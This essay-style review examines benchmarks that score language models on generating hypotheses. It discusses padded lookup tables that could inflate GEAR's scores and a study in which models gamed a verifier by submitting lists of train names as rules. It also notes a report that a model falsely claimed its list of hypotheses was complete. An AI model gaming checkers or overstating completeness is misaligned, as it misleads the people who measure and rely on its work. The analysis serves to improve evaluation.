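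β = 1 − 4/1,996 ≈ 0.998,

where the maximum is 1. By comparison, the highest γ for any of the nine real models on any benchmark was 3.42, and the highest β was 0.58.

GEAR's stopping rule never ends the run, because it requires three bad hypotheses and the model produces none. Each new function executes, fits the observations, and repeats earlier predictions on only 0.4% of the probes, far below the 80% cutoff. The model can continue as long as the tester allows, and each new function adds 0.996 to γ.

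He and colleagues consider a lookup table that stores the pairs for 1, 10 and 100 and has no output for any other number. This table gets a very low coverage score in GEAR, but adding "otherwise return 7" raises its coverage to 100%. He and colleagues justify the coverage score with Karl Popper's view that a hypothesis is better if it makes more testable claims. The padded table makes a testable claim about every input, but nobody has a reason to believe the claims that the added rule makes.

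The trick is less effective when there are few possible outputs. On ACRE, the first two constant functions cover both possible outputs, so GEAR would reject a third function. HypoSpace also limits the trick, because a model can't recover more hypotheses than are on the list.

GEAR's prompt forbids hard-coding, but its scores are the same whether or not the model obeys. This follows from how the scores are defined, and He and colleagues don't report any model exploiting it. Their results suggest that hard-coding wasn't common. The weaker models usually failed to fit the observations, whereas a lookup table fits them automatically. The two strongest models had a β of about 0.5 on List Functions, where a set of padded lookup tables would have scored nearly 1.

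The definitions matter more if someone trains a model on them. A padded table that disagrees with an earlier hypothesis almost everywhere gets a GEAR training score of nearly 1, so training would favour it over a real rule that disagrees less. He et al. trained their models only on hypotheses they had already collected, so the models couldn't discover padding by trial and error. A model could discover it if the training method scored the model's new attempts.

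### Green and grue

Philosophers know this difficulty from Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains with emeralds. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald examined after *t* should be green according to the first hypothesis and blue according to the second. One can create as many hypotheses like the second as one likes by changing *t* or replacing "blue" with another colour.

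The padded table has the same form as "grue", with the observed outputs in place of green and the constant *c* in place of blue.

Goodman argued that whether a rule refers to a particular time depends on the language it is stated in. This answers the objection that "grue" refers to a particular time and the table to particular inputs, while a real rule refers to neither. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. For someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" means grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so the definition of "green" now includes a time.

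The same thing can happen with programs. In the problem where 1, 10 and 100 all give 1, let function A return 1 on those three inputs and 7 on all others, and let function B return 7 on those three and 1 on all others. If a programming language had only A and B as its basic functions, a programmer would have to write "always 1" as "A on 1, 10 and 100, and B everywhere else". The simplest rule in the problem would then look like a list of exceptions.

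A consistency check can't distinguish a rule from a list of exceptions, because the two agree on everything the check examines. A tester can distinguish them by their form, but only after deciding which concepts count as basic. Goodman's own solution was to prefer "better entrenched" concepts, meaning those, like "green", that people have already used in many predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is inadequate too. A benchmark that adopted it would also penalize any unfamiliar concept, such as oxygen when Lavoisier proposed it.

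### Lists of trains

Language models sometimes submit a list where the tester wanted a rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, including details such as colour, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule for which trains go east. The prompt asks for a minimal rule that captures the underlying pattern, but an ordinary checker tests only whether the rule picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one.

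The rule "a train goes east if it has a red car" might pass this check, but so would a list of the eastbound trains by name. To tell these apart, Helff and colleagues also ran each answer on a copy of the puzzle that changed only the names of the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names doesn't. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the copy.

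The table shows some of the results. The pass rates are for the 250 hardest puzzles, and the first column combines the shortcuts with the rules that survived the renaming.

| Model | Pass on the original | Pass after renaming | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 68% | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 30% | 23% | 32 |
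| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 5% | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano found a real rule in 3% of the hard puzzles, but a tester who checked only consistency would conclude that it was the best of these models on them.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. None of the models without this training took any shortcuts, but neither did two OLMo-3 models that had it. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

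Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles, one with the ordinary checker and one with a checker that used renamed puzzles. With the ordinary checker, the model's rewards on original and renamed puzzles rose together for about 250 steps. After that, the reward kept rising on the originals but levelled off on the renamed puzzles. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points, on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the other checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is only one pair of runs with a small model, but the runs differed only in the checker, so the checker very probably caused the gap.

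Some shortcuts looked like rules. One of GPT-5's answers defined an eastbound train as one that has any of several cars, which it listed by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal their shortcuts. The answers alone can't establish that, and a model might write a list in this form simply because the prompt asked for a rule.

The checker accepts answers that the tester didn't intend to count, so the hypothesis count is wrong whether the model was exploiting the checker or had run out of hypotheses. I would treat this as a measurement problem and look for a better check.

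Helff and colleagues asked for only one rule per puzzle, so their results don't show how often models would submit lists when asked for many hypotheses. Models could well do so more often, because finding a new rule gets harder once they have used the obvious ones, and over 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles, where real rules were difficult to find.

### Penalising length

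With hundreds of observations, a limit on length would exclude most lookup tables, because a table grows with every observation and a rule doesn't. The limit is much less useful with three or four observations. For example, several functions return 1 for the inputs 1, 10 and 100. A line of Python that reverses the digits takes 24 characters, a lookup table that returns 1 for those inputs and 7 for everything else takes 36, and a line that multiplies the nonzero digits takes about 50. A limit of 40 characters would keep the table and reject the digit product, which is a real rule that fits all three observations.

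A rule's length also depends on the language it is written in, as Goodman's argument suggests. *ADVENT* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to invent new concepts for a rule-learning program. In its poker example, the program first needed ten clauses to define "one pair", one for each pair of positions in a five-card hand. After a language model supplied the concept "two cards in the hand have the same rank", the definition needed only one clause, plus one to define the concept. A length limit could therefore reject a correct rule just because the language has no short way to express it.

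### Rewarding hypotheses that explain more

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, measure simplicity by how many observations each hypothesis helps to explain. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, describes a fictional world with some facts missing and gives observations that those facts would explain. The model has to propose the missing facts. Its quality score is

(average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per reference hypothesis),

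where a "use" is one appearance in the proofs of the observations. The score is zero if any observation remains unexplained.

In the paper's example, the reference explanation has three hypotheses, each used three times: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. A model proposes the first two but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals", used twice, and "all squirrels are mammals", used once. It also adds "all cats are hairy", used once. Its five hypotheses average two uses, compared with three in the reference explanation, so the quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

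This handles lookup tables fairly well. Sun and Saparov found that models sometimes repeated the observations as their hypotheses. Such an answer counts as fully correct under their "weak accuracy" measure, which requires only that the hypotheses explain every observation. But a repeated observation explains only itself, so in the example above an answer made up entirely of them would have a quality of 0.33.

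The score is also lower for explanations that are cautious and correct. If some other rodent in the fictional world were not a mammal, "all rodents are mammals" would be false, but it would still score higher on the same observations than the separate, true claims about rats and squirrels.

The score wouldn't work directly in GEAR, because the score requires a reference explanation for comparison. Sun and Saparov's hypotheses are also parts of a single explanation, whereas GEAR's are rival explanations. A tester would have to score each rival separately, or the model would lose marks for offering more of them.

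### Penalising exceptions

*ABD*, the benchmark about default rules, penalises exceptions. Each problem has several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects and a default, such as "any object linked to one with property P has property Q, unless it is abnormal". The model writes one formula that defines the abnormal objects in all the worlds. A formula that called every object abnormal would satisfy any such default, so besides checking validity, the benchmark counts how many more exceptions the model's formula makes than the minimum that a solver finds.

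The results for four of the eleven models show that this penalty has a loophole. Formula size is the number of symbols, such as operators, predicates and variables.

| Model | Extra exceptions per world | Formula size | Valid in the worlds shown | Valid in new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 66 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 15 | 99% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.51 | 11 | 95% | 82% |
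| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.55 | 11 | 96% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 had by far the fewest extra exceptions, but its formulas were huge and seldom worked in new worlds. They appear to have divided the objects shown into small groups, each with its own condition, which is close to a lookup table.

The penalty can also count against a good rule. The designer built many of the problems around a planted rule. In two of the three settings, 57% of GPT-5.4's valid formulas had fewer exceptions than the planted rule, and those formulas averaged 90 symbols. A tester who ranked answers by exceptions would put them above the planted rule.

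Penalising length as well would help in ABD. Among valid formulas for problems that several models had solved, 85% of those as short as the planted rule or shorter also worked in new worlds, compared with 28% of the longer ones. A tester who rejected all the longer formulas would lose the 28% of them that worked and keep the 15% of the others that failed. The tester would also need to know the length of the planted rule.

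### Renaming the problem

Helff and colleagues' renaming test catches lists of names without penalising long rules. It works because the names of the trains are arbitrary, which isn't true of the inputs in many other problems. Swapping the numbers 12 and 40 would make digit reversal wrong on both, so a renaming test would reject a correct rule. In ACRE, the correct rule may be that red metal cubes switch the machine on, and it would fail if the tester renamed the colours.

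The tester therefore has to know beforehand which features are irrelevant labels. The designer of an artificial puzzle knows this, but a scientist may not. For example, a hospital's name might be irrelevant in one set of patient records but identify the source of an infection in another.

The renaming test also misses lists that describe their items without naming them. ABD's prompt forbids object names in formulas, so a model can't write "object 3 is abnormal", but it can write a description that fits only object 3. Renaming the objects doesn't affect a formula that contains no names, so every formula that obeys the prompt would pass the test. Yet most of GPT-5.4's formulas failed in new worlds.

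### Keeping a few cases hidden

New worlds expose these formulas because they contain new evidence. A tester who counts hypotheses can do the same by hiding a few observations and discarding the hypotheses that get them wrong. If many outputs are possible, a table with an arbitrary constant will almost certainly get even a single hidden case wrong.

But this filter rejects every reasonable hypothesis that happens to be false. In the earlier example, the hidden inputs were 12, 40, 305 and 1000, and the intended rule was digit reversal. If a hypothesis must get all four right, only digit reversal passes, so the count for the four rules in the original table falls from four to one and becomes a measure of held-out accuracy again.

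A more lenient filter could keep any hypothesis that gets at least one hidden case right. All four rules would pass, since each gives 1 for the input 1000. Among the padded tables, only those whose constant is 1, 4, 21 or 503 would pass, and the table with the constant 1 is the same as the rule "always 1". The filter would therefore let through at most three useless tables, however many the model submitted. It could still reject a sensible rule that was wrong on all the hidden cases, so hiding several kinds of cases would help.

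The lenient version doesn't work for yes-or-no outputs. One arbitrary function in sixteen would pass even a strict filter with four hidden cases, and a model with unlimited attempts could keep submitting such functions. The mix of hidden cases also matters, because a list of eastbound trains implies that every new train goes west and would pass any hidden set that contained only westbound trains.

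GEAR could apply the lenient filter to its list and grid puzzles by using the input–output pairs that it doesn't show the model. But the filter would need the correct outputs for those pairs, so GEAR would no longer work without labels. Some of the grid puzzles also have only three or four pairs in total, so few or none are left after the model is shown its observations.

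## What does a high count leave unmeasured?

A model may generate many real rules that fit the evidence, with no lookup tables among them, and still miss the true one. It may also be poor at judging which rules are likely, choosing between them, or recognising that the evidence leaves a question open.

### A long list without the truth

By the 1860s, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Suppose two language models have only the evidence available then.

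| Model | Hypotheses | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | An unseen planet near the Sun; two smaller planets; a ring of dust; a slightly flattened Sun | 4 |
| B | Gravity near the Sun departs from Newton's law by a small, specified amount | 1 |

Model A has the higher count, and its four hypotheses predict different telescope observations. But all four keep Newton's theory, and the shift turned out to be a consequence of the theory that replaced it, Einstein's general relativity. If Model B has the right amount for the shift, it has the right explanation.

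An unseen planet was a sensible guess to explain Mercury's orbit, because the same idea had explained the irregular orbit of Uranus and led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers even named the supposed planet Vulcan, but it didn't exist.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen would call Model A's list a bad lot. In 1989 he used the idea to criticise inference to the best explanation, Harman's rule that one should believe the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. People can only compare the hypotheses they have thought of. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) points out that this is a problem even if the best possible explanation is generally true. Believing the best hypothesis on one's own list also requires assuming that the list includes the best possible one. Van Fraassen thought it implausible that people have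 a special gift for including it.

A complete list like those in HypoSpace avoids part of the problem, because it includes the rule that produced the observations. If every hypothesis on the list is equally likely to be that rule, a model's chance of having found it equals its recovery. But GPT-5 found only simple rules in the hard genetics task, so its chance there was higher than its recovery if the true rule was simple, and zero if it was complex. Nobody can calculate these chances for an open-ended problem.

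One reply to van Fraassen is to add "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses, which guarantees that something on it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) links this proposal to Peter Lipton and objects that the added hypothesis usually predicts nothing. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, illustrates the difficulty with someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains the scene, so it would automatically beat "nobody broke in", which explains none of it. Any other hypothesis that explained the scene, however far-fetched, would also beat its own denial. GEAR couldn't use the added hypothesis either, since no function gives the predictions of "none of the above".

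Other replies change the rule of inference. Lipton and Alan Musgrave would accept the best hypothesis only if it is also good enough, but there is no agreed criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others on the list, and it could still be far from the truth. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only to people with justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, and people usually acquire those beliefs late in an inquiry. A model that produces many hypotheses could help by suggesting easily available explanations that someone had overlooked, but the length of its list wouldn't show that none were missing.

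Jonah Schupbach rejects the objection altogether, arguing that a rule of inference has to make good use of the hypotheses it receives, not supply good ones. Dellsén thinks this reply and two of Lipton's fail. Even if Schupbach is right about the rule, someone still has to supply the hypotheses, and a count doesn't establish that any of them is true.

Van Fraassen's argument doesn't show how often lists are bad. Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that we can answer this from the history of science. The evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's mechanics also supported Newton's, but in each case scientists hadn't yet thought of the later theory. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have well-supported rivals that nobody has conceived, as he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination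 of Scientific Theory*.

Philip Kitcher had already argued, in response to a related worry, that scientists needn't doubt a theory because of a possible rival until someone produces that rival. Chakravartty (2008) argues that someone who believes only selected parts of a theory can avoid the problem of unconceived alternatives. Other critics say that individual scientists can fail to think of an alternative without science as a whole failing. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, finds two answers to this criticism inadequate. Magnus (2009) defends a more limited version of Stanford's view, in which unconceived alternatives explain why science falls short when it does.

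The point about science as a whole suggests pooling hypotheses from several language models. Pooling would help less if the models favour the same ones, as they often did in Hou and Tang's logic puzzles.

### Equal weight for unequal hypotheses

A count gives every consistent hypothesis the same weight, even when the evidence makes some far more probable than others. For example, in the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, a computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. People see a few of the numbers and judge which others the program would produce. Both "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit 16, 8, 2 and 64, but people tend to prefer "powers of two", the more specific rule.

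They have a good reason. Suppose the program draws each number at random from all the numbers its rule allows. If the rule allows |*h*| numbers, the probability of drawing a particular sequence of *n* of them is

1 / |*h*|^*n*.

The range contains seven powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers, so under the size principle each new example favours powers of two over even numbers by a further factor of 50/7.

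| Examples seen | How much more probable they are under "powers of two" |
|---|---|
| 16 | 7 times |
| 16, 8 | 51 times |
| 16, 8, 2 | 364 times |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 2,603 times |

If the rule were "even numbers", four powers of two in a row would be a suspicious coincidence, with a probability of about one in 4,800.

Tenenbaum used 33 possible rules, such as odd numbers, squares, multiples of three and numbers ending in 6. Only "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit all four examples. If the two start out equally likely, the examples raise the probability of "powers of two" to 99.96%. But a model that listed only one of these two rules would have a recovery of 50%, whichever one it listed.

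The size principle depends on how the examples arise. If a person chooses 16, 8, 2 and 64 and the program only confirms that each fits, both rules predict "yes" every time, so the answers give no reason to prefer either. GEAR's problems are similar, because every consistent function gives the observed outputs for the observed inputs. Any preference between the functions has to come from something else, such as simplicity or knowledge of how puzzle authors pick their examples.

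Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested whether five language models favour the more specific rule as people do. They gave each model one to four numbers produced by a program and asked, for every number from 1 to 100, whether the program would produce it too. They then checked which of the rules that fitted the examples best matched the model's answers. They compared the models with 606 people who had played the game in an earlier study. They also made a version with 500 cities, in which Frankfurt and Marseille could be examples of European cities or of cities in the northern hemisphere.

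The more examples people saw, the more strongly their answers favoured the smallest rule that fitted. With plain instructions, most of the models did no better than random answers, and extra examples seldom helped, though GPT-4o improved slightly when it saw three or four. One reason for the poor results is that the models accepted too many numbers. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers, while people accepted 24%.

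GPT-4o was nearly always right about the properties of individual numbers, so it didn't lack knowledge. When the prompt listed the properties of each example and of the number in question, its answers closely matched people's. Two worked examples of reasoning about properties had a similar effect. Results for the other four models were less consistent, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models reason better about such examples when they have explicit access to the possible rules. If so, asking a model to list hypotheses first might help it weigh them. But a simpler explanation is that the model could be saying yes only to numbers that have every property the examples share. Given 16 alone, it would accept only 16, because no other number in the range is a square, ends in 6 and is divisible by 8. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, it would accept all the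 powers of two except 1. Its answers would come closer to the smallest rule as examples accumulated, even though it never compared the rules' probabilities.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not need the extra help. GEAR's and HypoSpace's scores would not show whether they do, because neither benchmark has models estimate how likely their hypotheses are.

### Choosing one

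A user usually needs to act on one hypothesis, or at least decide which to test first. In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues can compare choosing a hypothesis with generating one because some of the datasets test both. In ART, for instance, the model is given two observations from a short story and has to explain what happened between them, either by choosing between explanations or by writing its own.

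| Dataset | Average accuracy when choosing | Average accuracy when writing |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | 82.8% | 47.5% |

The gap exaggerates how much easier choosing is, because guessing between the two options in these versions would score 50%. The judge model may also have rejected good written explanations that differed from the reference. When several options could be right and the tested model had to identify all of them, its accuracy was 10.6 points lower on average than when it had to choose just one.

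A system can choose well between explanations without being able to generate any. Jev, a commercial decision system included in the tests, picks from a list and returns probabilities without writing text, so its hypothesis count would be zero on any problem. It still scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE, close to the best language models. It did much worse on True Detective, a set of long mystery stories, where it scored 36.0% and the best language model scored 73.3%. Choosing well between short explanations therefore doesn't guarantee choosing well when the evidence is spread over many pages.

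Jev is an awkward case for another of Lipton's replies to van Fraassen. Lipton argued that people who can reliably tell which hypothesis is best must also tend to think of the true one. He was writing about scientists, whose background knowledge may help with both tasks. An AI system can have one of these abilities and entirely lack the other, at least for short everyday explanations.

Salimi and colleagues also used a judge model to rate the written reasoning of three language models on several scales from 0 to 1.

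| Average rating | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of hypotheses | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Thoroughness in comparing hypotheses | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Share of the observations covered | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Wrong answers came with more varied hypotheses and less thorough comparison. Variety may not have caused the errors, because a hard case could lead a model both to consider more possibilities and make more mistakes. Still, using variety as a sign of good reasoning would have favoured the wrong answers here.

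A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the model missed the right explanation or rejected it. Even when the answer is right, the model may have ignored a contradiction while reasoning, or its reasoning may have had little connection with its answer. The written reasoning gives some evidence of which happened, though Salimi and colleagues caution that it isn't a faithful record of what the model computed. They also haven't systematically measured their judge model's accuracy.

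A single final answer also can't show whether new evidence would change the model's choice. Salimi and colleagues tested this with AthenaBench, in which a model must identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks. In each run, a model received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and named a group after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, it named the same group every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Since the best model ended with 44% accuracy and the average was about 20%, most of the answers the models kept were wrong.

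Some of the models might have revised their answers more if they could have reasoned first. Salimi and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning for these runs, except in Gemini-3.8-Flash, where they could only minimize it. But revising often was not better in itself. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never reached the right group.

### Knowing when a question is still open

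The examples in a puzzle can settle the answer to a new case without settling the rule, as in Alpay and Alakkad's three-bit problem. They can also leave both the rule and the answer open, and then it may be best not to choose an answer. *SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) tested whether language models can tell these two situations apart.

Their benchmark uses invented languages. Eight yes-or-no features of vocabulary and grammar define 2^8 = 256 possible languages. The prompt gives a logical condition that excludes half of them, leaving 128. It then gives three dictionary entries, such as *pudo* = red, *levu* = see and *reze* = dog. Each entry halves the number again, leaving 16 after the third.

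In this example, all 16 remaining languages translate *helu* as "fox", so a model should answer a question about *helu*. But eight of them put the subject first and eight put the verb first, so a model should decline to answer a question about word order. In every pair of questions in the benchmark, both questions come with the same evidence, but only one has a definite answer.

In an earlier version, a model could tell from the number of languages still possible whether the question had an answer. Xu and Guan therefore fixed that number at 16 in every case, so that a model has to work out what the remaining languages imply.

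A model can show that a question is open by finding just two hypotheses that disagree about the answer. If it picked four of the 16 languages at random, it would have a 92% chance of including both word orders. It would have to check all 16, or find an argument that covers them all, to show that the question is settled. In another problem, where only one of the 16 languages gave a different answer, the model could list the other 15, for a recovery of 94%, and miss that the question is open.

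Xu and Guan first tested eight models with up to 32 billion parameters and told them to reason silently and return only the answer. They measured a "decision signal", the share of settled questions a model answers minus the share of open questions it answers. A perfect model would have a signal of 1. These models had signals between −0.010 and 0.017, so they were about as likely to answer an open question as a settled one. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question, and Qwen2.5-32B declined almost all of them.

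They then let some models write out their reasoning. The score in the table is the average of the share of settled questions answered correctly and the share of open questions declined. A model that always declined would score 0.5. The last column shows how many of the 192 groups the model got completely right, meaning all eight questions, two for each of four sets of dictionary entries.

| Model | Written reasoning | Decision signal | Score | Complete groups |
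|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | no | −0.001 | 0.224 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | yes | 0.029 | 0.279 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | no | −0.005 | 0.408 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 0.431 | 0.671 | 11 |

Only the large model, and only when it wrote out its reasoning, could tell open questions from settled ones to any useful extent. The small model wrote an average of 3,868 tokens (words or parts of words) per question with almost no benefit.

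The published figures imply that the large model gave a definite answer to roughly 73% of the settled questions and 30% of the open ones, which have no definite answer. A complete group requires eight correct responses. A model with the same error rates and independent mistakes would complete around ten groups, so the low count of 11 adds little to what the error rates already show.

A simple program that read only the prompt got all 12,288 questions in the benchmark right, so the models had all the information they needed. Deciding whether to answer takes at most four logical operations on three features. The prompt also spelled out the procedure, so the test measures whether a model can follow it, which is easier than noticing unprompted that a question is open. Xu and Guan tested only one large model with written reasoning, from 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may do much better.

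A related ability is knowing whether one's list is complete. For the HypoSpace problem with 40 listed formulas, Chen and colleagues searched the explanations from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 for phrases that showed why each model had stopped. They counted "all possible" and "exhausted" as claims to have found everything, and "should cover" and "infinitely long" as claims to have found enough.

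GPT-4o stopped after only nine formulas with a message that it had found everything, while Gemini and Grok-4 stopped with messages that they had found enough. All three models generated the shortest formulas first and mostly stopped before reaching those with four or five operators. Chen and colleagues call this "false convergence", meaning that a model stops as if it had finished when it hasn't.

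The term fits GPT-4o better than the other two models. A response that stops because formulas can be infinitely long gives a poor reason for a finite list, but it doesn't present the list as complete. The test used only one problem, so it doesn't show how often responses include a claim of completeness. Someone who believed GPT-4o's claim would have stopped looking with 31 formulas missing, though many of those are longer versions of functions that may already be on its list.
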